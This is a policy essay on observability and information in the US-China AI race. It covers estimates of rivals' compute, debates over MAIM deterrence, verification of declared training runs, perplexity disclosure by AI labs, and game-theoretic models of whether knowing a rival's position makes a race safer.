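Estimating computing power from electricity is harder. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site will have 351 megawatts and the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, which would double its electrical power but increase its computing power by only about three-quarters. An analyst who assumed that the two grew in proportion would expect 167,000 H100s, nearly a fifth more than Epoch AI projects. That error would still be far smaller than the Air Force's error about Soviet missiles in 1961.

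A country can estimate how much computing power a rival has without knowing what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, but concludes that Washington cannot know how China uses it without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Chips are also hard to track on their way to a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border sensors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips measure the delay of signals from several known places, which could locate them to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

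Even with a perfect count of chips, a rival would still be unsure how good the models are. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests, but their chart covers models whose computing power differs about a thousandfold. Over so wide a range, computing power can explain most of the variation in performance and still be a poor guide to which of two rivals is ahead when one has twice as many chips as the other.

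In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came unexpectedly close to the best American ones. R1 cost considerably less to develop and needed much less infrastructure, partly because DeepSeek had improved its algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Analysts who counted China's chips would have underestimated DeepSeek, which makes this a false negative. The mistake was mild because DeepSeek published the model, so anyone could test it. If the company had kept R1 for the Chinese government, the mistake could have lasted much longer.

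### Would a rival notice in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold uses the DeepSeek case to argue that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress, and that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that needed few chips.

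Arnold also thinks progress could be too fast for spies to follow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. However, the rival has to notice the recursion first. If research went ten times faster than normal and the rival took three months to detect and confirm this, the project would by then have made two and a half years of ordinary progress. The rival could still act if the whole process took two years, but probably not if it took four months. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so there is little evidence for either side's estimate of its speed.

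Development is also spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier AI, some with several sites, and there are others in allied countries. He thinks China can watch American projects more easily than the reverse, because American companies are badly protected and China's government is far freer to watch for foreign spies. Hendrycks and Khoja can point out that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few enormous data centres. Their point holds for the final training of a model, but the idea that makes it possible could come from a small team anywhere. Americans do have one advantage, which is that they can download and test many of the leading Chinese models.

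Arnold's objection to espionage seems the strongest of the four. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so watching a rival can speed up the race. The cybersecurity dilemma also applies, because spying and sabotage are separate steps on MAIM's escalation ladder but may begin with the same stolen password.

The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its progress, or to spread false reports that it is behind. Khrushchev had the opposite incentive in 1959, when he exaggerated his missile force to deter an attack. But AI companies have to impress investors and customers, so a government would find it hard to make all of them look less capable than they are. It could more easily understate the progress of a single secret project.

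Hendrycks and Khoja answer much of this by saying that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create these problems, but following it would mean preparing attacks and making that readiness known, so a mistaken estimate could lead to violence sooner. Whether this makes matters worse depends on what governments would do otherwise. If they would attack each other's projects anyway, agreed steps and regular talks would help. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a nuclear-armed state over an apparently harmless activity. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, which is hard to see from outside.

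### A red line that is hard to see

A deterrent threat usually needs a red line, an action that will provoke a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals could not monitor this line. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

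A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from stolen messages and satellite photographs how close a rival is to automating AI research. There may be no single day on which that happens, because AI already helps researchers and each new model takes over a little more of their work. A company that trains a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends to. Even developers cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it after training by giving it new tools.

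MIRI also finds the plan for obtaining inspections circular. Under the plan, a state demands inspections by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, but without inspections it may not know whether the project is dangerous. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be blackmail and much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with espionage and vague warnings, then clarify the line through talks and early, limited sabotage.

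This partly answers the charge of circularity, because spies can supply enough information to start with. The comparison with the power grid is less convincing. A government would know that its cities had lost electricity, even if it had trouble finding out who was responsible, whereas an intelligence recursion could begin in a data centre that looked the same as it had the week before. Uncertainty about how a rival will respond may encourage caution, but governments would still need to know whether anyone had crossed the line.

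The other dispute is over what sabotage could achieve. MIRI points out that developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. A state that thought it was competing for control of the world might accept a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that delay is still useful, because protecting a project takes money and time that would otherwise go to research. They add that a state which hardened its project and refused all talks would confirm that it had hostile intentions.

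It would be risky for a rival to infer from tighter security that an AI company was hiding a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and other thieves, and the same measures would also keep out foreign governments' spies. The rival would have to decide whether the company meant to stop criminals or to conceal its plans. This is an example of Jervis's security dilemma, because a measure taken for protection can look threatening to a rival.

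MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of chips in data centres. Rivals could see both and would have years to respond. This line would also block a lot of useful and harmless AI. MIRI accepts that because it wants to prevent advanced AI altogether, but governments that want the economic benefits probably would not.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

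The technology partly determines whether states could agree on such a line instead of enforcing it by sabotage. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy (integration). When the uses are hard to distinguish, a state needs closer inspections to detect cheating, and those inspections will expose more unrelated secrets if the technology is highly integrated.

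They tested the theory on 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 episodes) | Limits with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft (16) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Close inspections are acceptable: nuclear technology (6) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, later space technology (5) |

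A technology can become easier to limit, as long-range missiles did. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. When the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their ICBMs in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

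Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to prove that it was harmless. By then satellites had also come to serve so many military and commercial purposes that inspecting them would have revealed far too much.

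Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The same model can help a company schedule deliveries and an army plan an invasion, and an inspector who studied it closely enough to learn its purpose could also learn how to copy it. They suggest limiting what states do with AI, since other states can observe the effects, though this means responding only after the harm is done.

Their evidence is weaker for limits on computing power than for limits on AI weapons. Their data exclude technologies that are only components of weapons or means of making them, such as microprocessors. They say most of the excluded technologies would also have been widely used, with military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones. But under a rule covering every training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for customers,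 which may be easier than the separation of military from civilian runs that such a rule would make unnecessary.

The integration of military and civilian computing remains a serious difficulty for monitoring. Unlike a nuclear reactor, a large data centre may serve both a country's army and its banks at the same time.

### Declaring a training run

In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on specified chips. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was about to attempt.

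AI laboratories, cloud companies and other owners of large computing clusters would keep records that were hard to alter secretly. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask to visit a site if it found a mismatch. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious violation and what would follow one.

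| What the monitor might need | What it might also learn |
|---|---|
| An inventory of chips | How quickly the country could expand its computing in an emergency |
| How the chips connect to each other | How a laboratory organises its most valuable process |
| How busy the chips are, and when they fail | Bottlenecks and the reliability of the national supply |
| Network traffic and details of the workload | Which sites do military or intelligence work |
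| Repeated reports over several months | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and when its next model is due |

These risks expose the agreement to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. Better analysis could help if it provided more assurance from less information, but Daley argues that it could make the trade-off worse, because software that finds a hidden training run can also find secrets in the records.

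An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose each type of record a country shares raises the monitor's chance of detecting cheating by 20 percentage points and does 3 units of harm to the country's security. The monitor insists on a 60% chance of detection, and the country will accept at most 10 units of harm. Three types of record give a 60% chance and do 9 units of harm, so both sides can agree. Now suppose better software raises the gain from each type to 25 points but the harm to 5 units. Three types would do 15 units of harm, which the country would reject, and two would give only a 50% chance of detection, which the monitor would reject. The agreement fails even though the monitor has become better at detecting cheating. If the software had raised the gain to 30 points, two types would have been enough.

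The outcome therefore depends on whether analysis improves faster at detecting violations than at everything else. The inspected country also has to allow for future models, since its rival can keep the records and study them again. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, adds that a monitor has to prove that it collects only what the agreement allows. This is easy for a camera with a fixed resolution but much harder for an AI system, whose owner may not fully understand it and would not want to reveal how it works.

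Daley describes a cycle that could follow. Fear of spying leads a country to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. To slow the cycle, he wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected country check what the systems record. Engineers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in a few limited tasks, but they have not shown that the method would work against a determined government.

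A country could evade the rule by building a secret data centre, though a large one would be difficult to hide. It could also split one training run among several companies to keep each part below the threshold. Or it could obey the rule and use better algorithms to get a more powerful model from the permitted amount of computation, as DeepSeek did with limited resources. Some models now give better answers by spending longer on each problem after training, which a rule about training would not cover. Daley accepts that the threshold would need regular revision and regards it as an early warning, not a limit on what AI can do.

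Governments would still have to decide how much doubt they could tolerate. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three, though neither number was based on seismology. American opponents of a ban also warned that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but would have been hard to do in secret. The treaty the superpowers signed that year did not ban underground tests.

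Daley's case is weakest in assuming that each country would rather be warned of the other's moves than be able to surprise it. He acknowledges that a country which expects a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to announce its next step. An agreement is therefore most likely when both countries believe a lead would not last, whereas in MAIM states resort to sabotage because they believe a lead would be permanent.

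### Publishing the score

Companies can also disclose their progress without a treaty. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published part of a record it had kept private for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Language models first learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model assigns a probability *p* to each piece that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of the training data. This loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems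 in mathematics. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the earlier model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely answers.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its best models in September. A satellite could not have confirmed the pause, because the data centre could have been running other work during those weeks.

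Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it improves when a company finds a better algorithm as well as when it buys more hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to computing power as a measure for this reason. An honestly reported perplexity score might have given some warning of DeepSeek's progress.

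But the score leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which teaches it to solve problems and write software. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A rival who saw only their loss, about 0.904 for both, would have thought them equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5.

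A limit on loss could also change how companies build AI. Kaplan warned that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would spend the money on later stages of training.

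Outsiders also cannot check the scores. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic may mean different things. A common test would make the scores comparable, but once it was public, a company could train its models on the answers. Pachocki acknowledged that even OpenAI's limited disclosure gave competitors a clearer view of its position. A company has less to lose from such disclosure when it is ahead or when others publish too.

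The published curves are more useful to American companies watching each other than to China's government, which has no particular reason to believe them. Kaplan's suggestion of placing outside evaluators inside laboratories would help the companies monitor each other. But an American evaluator would not reassure China's government, and a Chinese one would see the kind of secrets that Daley expects countries to protect.

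## A model of technology races: when knowing a rival's position raises the danger

Proposals to publish scores or declare training runs rest on the hope that rivals will be more careful once they know how far along the others are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used game theory to work out when that happens. In their model, two states race to build a powerful new technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each can go faster by giving up safety, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms both.

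### How the race works

Each state *i* has a capability *x_i*, between 0 and a maximum μ, that reflects things like its wealth and military spending. It then chooses a level of safety *s_i* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins and deploys it. More safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race, *k_i*, is *x_i* − *s_i*. A weaker state can therefore overtake a stronger one by choosing less safety.

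Luck matters too. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

*P_i* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k_i* − *k_j*)))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small lead wins. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning. If *m* is 10, the same lead gives 73%. Decisiveness is low when scientists are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they know what to build and the better-equipped team will probably finish first.

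Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing. Its expected payoff is

*u_i* = *s_i* *P_i* + (1 − η) *s_j* *P_j*

At full enmity (η = 1), a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model compares three situations. In the unknown case, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. A government may know how many scientists and computers it has, for example, without knowing whether they are the right resources for the problem. In the private case, each state knows only its own capability. In the public case, each state knows both capabilities.

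### A worked example

Suppose enmity is full, decisiveness is 10, and each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. These values are invented, so the results illustrate the model rather than forecast real outcomes.

At full enmity, a state wants to maximise *s_i* *P_i*, its chance of winning the race and then avoiding a disaster. Extra safety makes a victory more valuable but less likely. When both capabilities are public, these effects balance when a state's safety equals 1/(*m* × its rival's chance of winning). If *m* is 10, two states that know they are equally capable each have a 50% chance of winning and choose a safety level of 1/(10 × 0.5), or 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster whoever wins.

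If the states know that they stand at 1 and 0, the leader can be careful. It chooses a safety level of 0.90 and still wins 89% of the time. The laggard chooses 0.11, and the overall risk is 18%.

In the unknown case, each state must choose a single safety level for every possible pairing. In many pairings, the gap is too large for a little more speed to change the winner, so the states have less reason to cut corners. Both choose a safety level of 0.58, and the risk is 42%.

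| What the states know | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| They are 0.5 apart | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| They are 1 apart | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.58 | 42% |

At full enmity, a laggard that knows how far behind it is will be even more reckless than a state that knows it is level, because it has nothing to lose. The risk still falls, because the leader is much more careful and usually wins. With less enmity the laggard would be more careful too, since it would benefit somewhat if its rival won safely.

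Public information makes this race safer than complete ignorance only if the gap between the states exceeds about 0.72, which happens in just 8% of pairings. Averaged over all pairings, the risk with public information is about two-thirds.

The danger between rivals who know they are equal depends heavily on decisiveness. If *m* were 5 instead of 10, they would choose safety of 0.4, and the risk would be 60%. If *m* were 2, they would take no risk, because cutting corners would add too little to their chance of winning.

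### Is it better to know your rival's position?

A government can rarely choose to be ignorant of its own capability, so the most important comparison for policy is between private and public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the ranking reverses when *m* is about 6.

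In the model, public information has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. With private information, a strong state can guess that it is probably leading and be careful, but a weak one takes risks without knowing whether it needs to. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are closely matched quickly become more cautious, because a small advantage in speed no longer decides the race. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

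The ranking calls for some caution because the formula for the private case appears to calculate a state's chance of winning from its capability alone, although the state's choice of safety also affects its performance. This omission makes no difference when the better performer always wins, because more capable states also perform better in equilibrium. At lower decisiveness, the omission could make private information look more dangerous than it is. The results for the worked example do not depend on this formula.

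An earlier model of teams racing to build the first true AI was more pessimistic about information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that the danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper calls this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. The payoffs are the same as in the later model, but the team with the highest performance always wins, as if decisiveness were infinite.

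This assumption causes most of the difference. If two teams know they are level and luck plays no part, a team that cuts safety even slightly is certain to win. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until neither has any safety left. When luck also affects the outcome, a small cut raises a team's chance of winning only a little, so the teams stop cutting sooner.

Enmity also matters. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

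| Enmity and range of capability | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, capability 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, public information is safer than private information even though luck plays no part. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this exception and suggested that teams share more when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. In both models, the race is at least as safe when teams know no one's capability as when each team knows only its own.

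### The historical evidence

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily on it, and in 1945 went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was very unlikely.

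The timing fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. That made losing to Germany much worse, so higher enmity could explain the same change. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. His statement is better evidence that beliefs about a rival's progress mattered.

The missile gap is their example of a dangerous race with private information. They argue that the United States might not have built so many missiles if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few it had. This is plausible for the early orders, but Washington kept to its plans after satellites corrected the estimate in 1961. Khrushchev had also misled the Americans, whereas states in the model may know nothing but cannot be deceived.

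South Africa fits the model better. It built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not race to match it. But few of them could have done so, and one case cannot show that secrecy usually prevents races.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single race in which the only danger comes from deploying an unsafe technology. A state cannot sabotage its rival's project or attack before the rival finishes, although in reality private information can contribute to war. Leaving out these actions can make either openness or secrecy look safer than it is. Two states that know they are level may be tempted to sabotage each other, and a state that wrongly fears it is losing may attack a rival that was never close.

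The states in the model also cannot learn during the race or choose what to disclose. In reality, a leader may want to discourage its rival by showing how far ahead it is, while a laggard may want to hide its position, so a rival can learn something from a refusal to disclose. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying voluntary disclosure and spying, as well as races whose decisiveness changes or is uncertain. A government that thinks its rival considers the race decisive might cut safety even if it privately disagrees.

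In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests also add to the danger, both states choose less safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly hostile laggard may gamble on an unsafe technology when it is close behind. The shared risk can therefore fall if the laggard catches up, so a level race is not always the most dangerous.

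At full enmity, the model assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing, an assumption that matters particularly for AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and allows a disaster to be much worse than losing. If the states fear losing control of the technology enough, each prefers to pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, near-equality and confidence about who would win still encourage them to race.

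In the worked example, rivals choose more safety when a disaster is worse for them than losing. If losing safely is still worth 0 and winning 1, but a disaster is worth −1, two rivals who know they are equally capable would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If a disaster were worth −4, they would choose full safety. A government's fear of the technology can therefore matter as much as its knowledge of its rival, and the rival may find that fear even harder to observe than capability.

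### Tests and extensions in 2026

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing. That chance could rise to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

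The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when behind and less when ahead.

This resembles the cautious leader and reckless laggard of the worked example. However, the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect of position was statistically weaker than the effect of the opponent's last move. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment did not vary what players knew about each other, so it does not test whether public information is safer than private information.

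Two other papers study races in which developers can respond to each other over time. Openness then has a benefit that doesn't appear in models where developers choose their level of safety only once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If one firm stops and its rival is slow to notice, the rival keeps advancing, so the first firm falls behind while the danger continues to grow. When detection is slow enough, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes, even if they would have stopped had they been able to see each other clearly.

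Faster detection can also make an early stop impossible. If each firm only moderately trusts the other to be rational, better monitoring can tempt it to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. An early stop can then become possible again only when detection is very fast.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that could slow down to let safety research keep up. Each is willing to slow down because it expects its rival to start racing if it speeds up. But AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a firm that cheats can build a lead secretly. If safety research advances at 60% of the firms' top speed and new models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats can gain the equivalent of 2.4 months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts.

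This delay matters most when the danger is moderate, because the firms can then keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short. If the danger is low, they race however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace despite long delays. The paper suggests shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators track internal models. It models companies, but the authors think the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) raises a similar concern about agreements between two countries, linking the cost of deterring a violation to the time available to respond.

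These models have different implications for openness because they cover different decisions. When states make a single choice about safety and cannot coordinate, learning that they are level can make both more reckless. But when they have already agreed to slow down, each needs to see whether the other is keeping its word. An agreement could have each side reveal how fast it is moving without revealing exactly how close they are.
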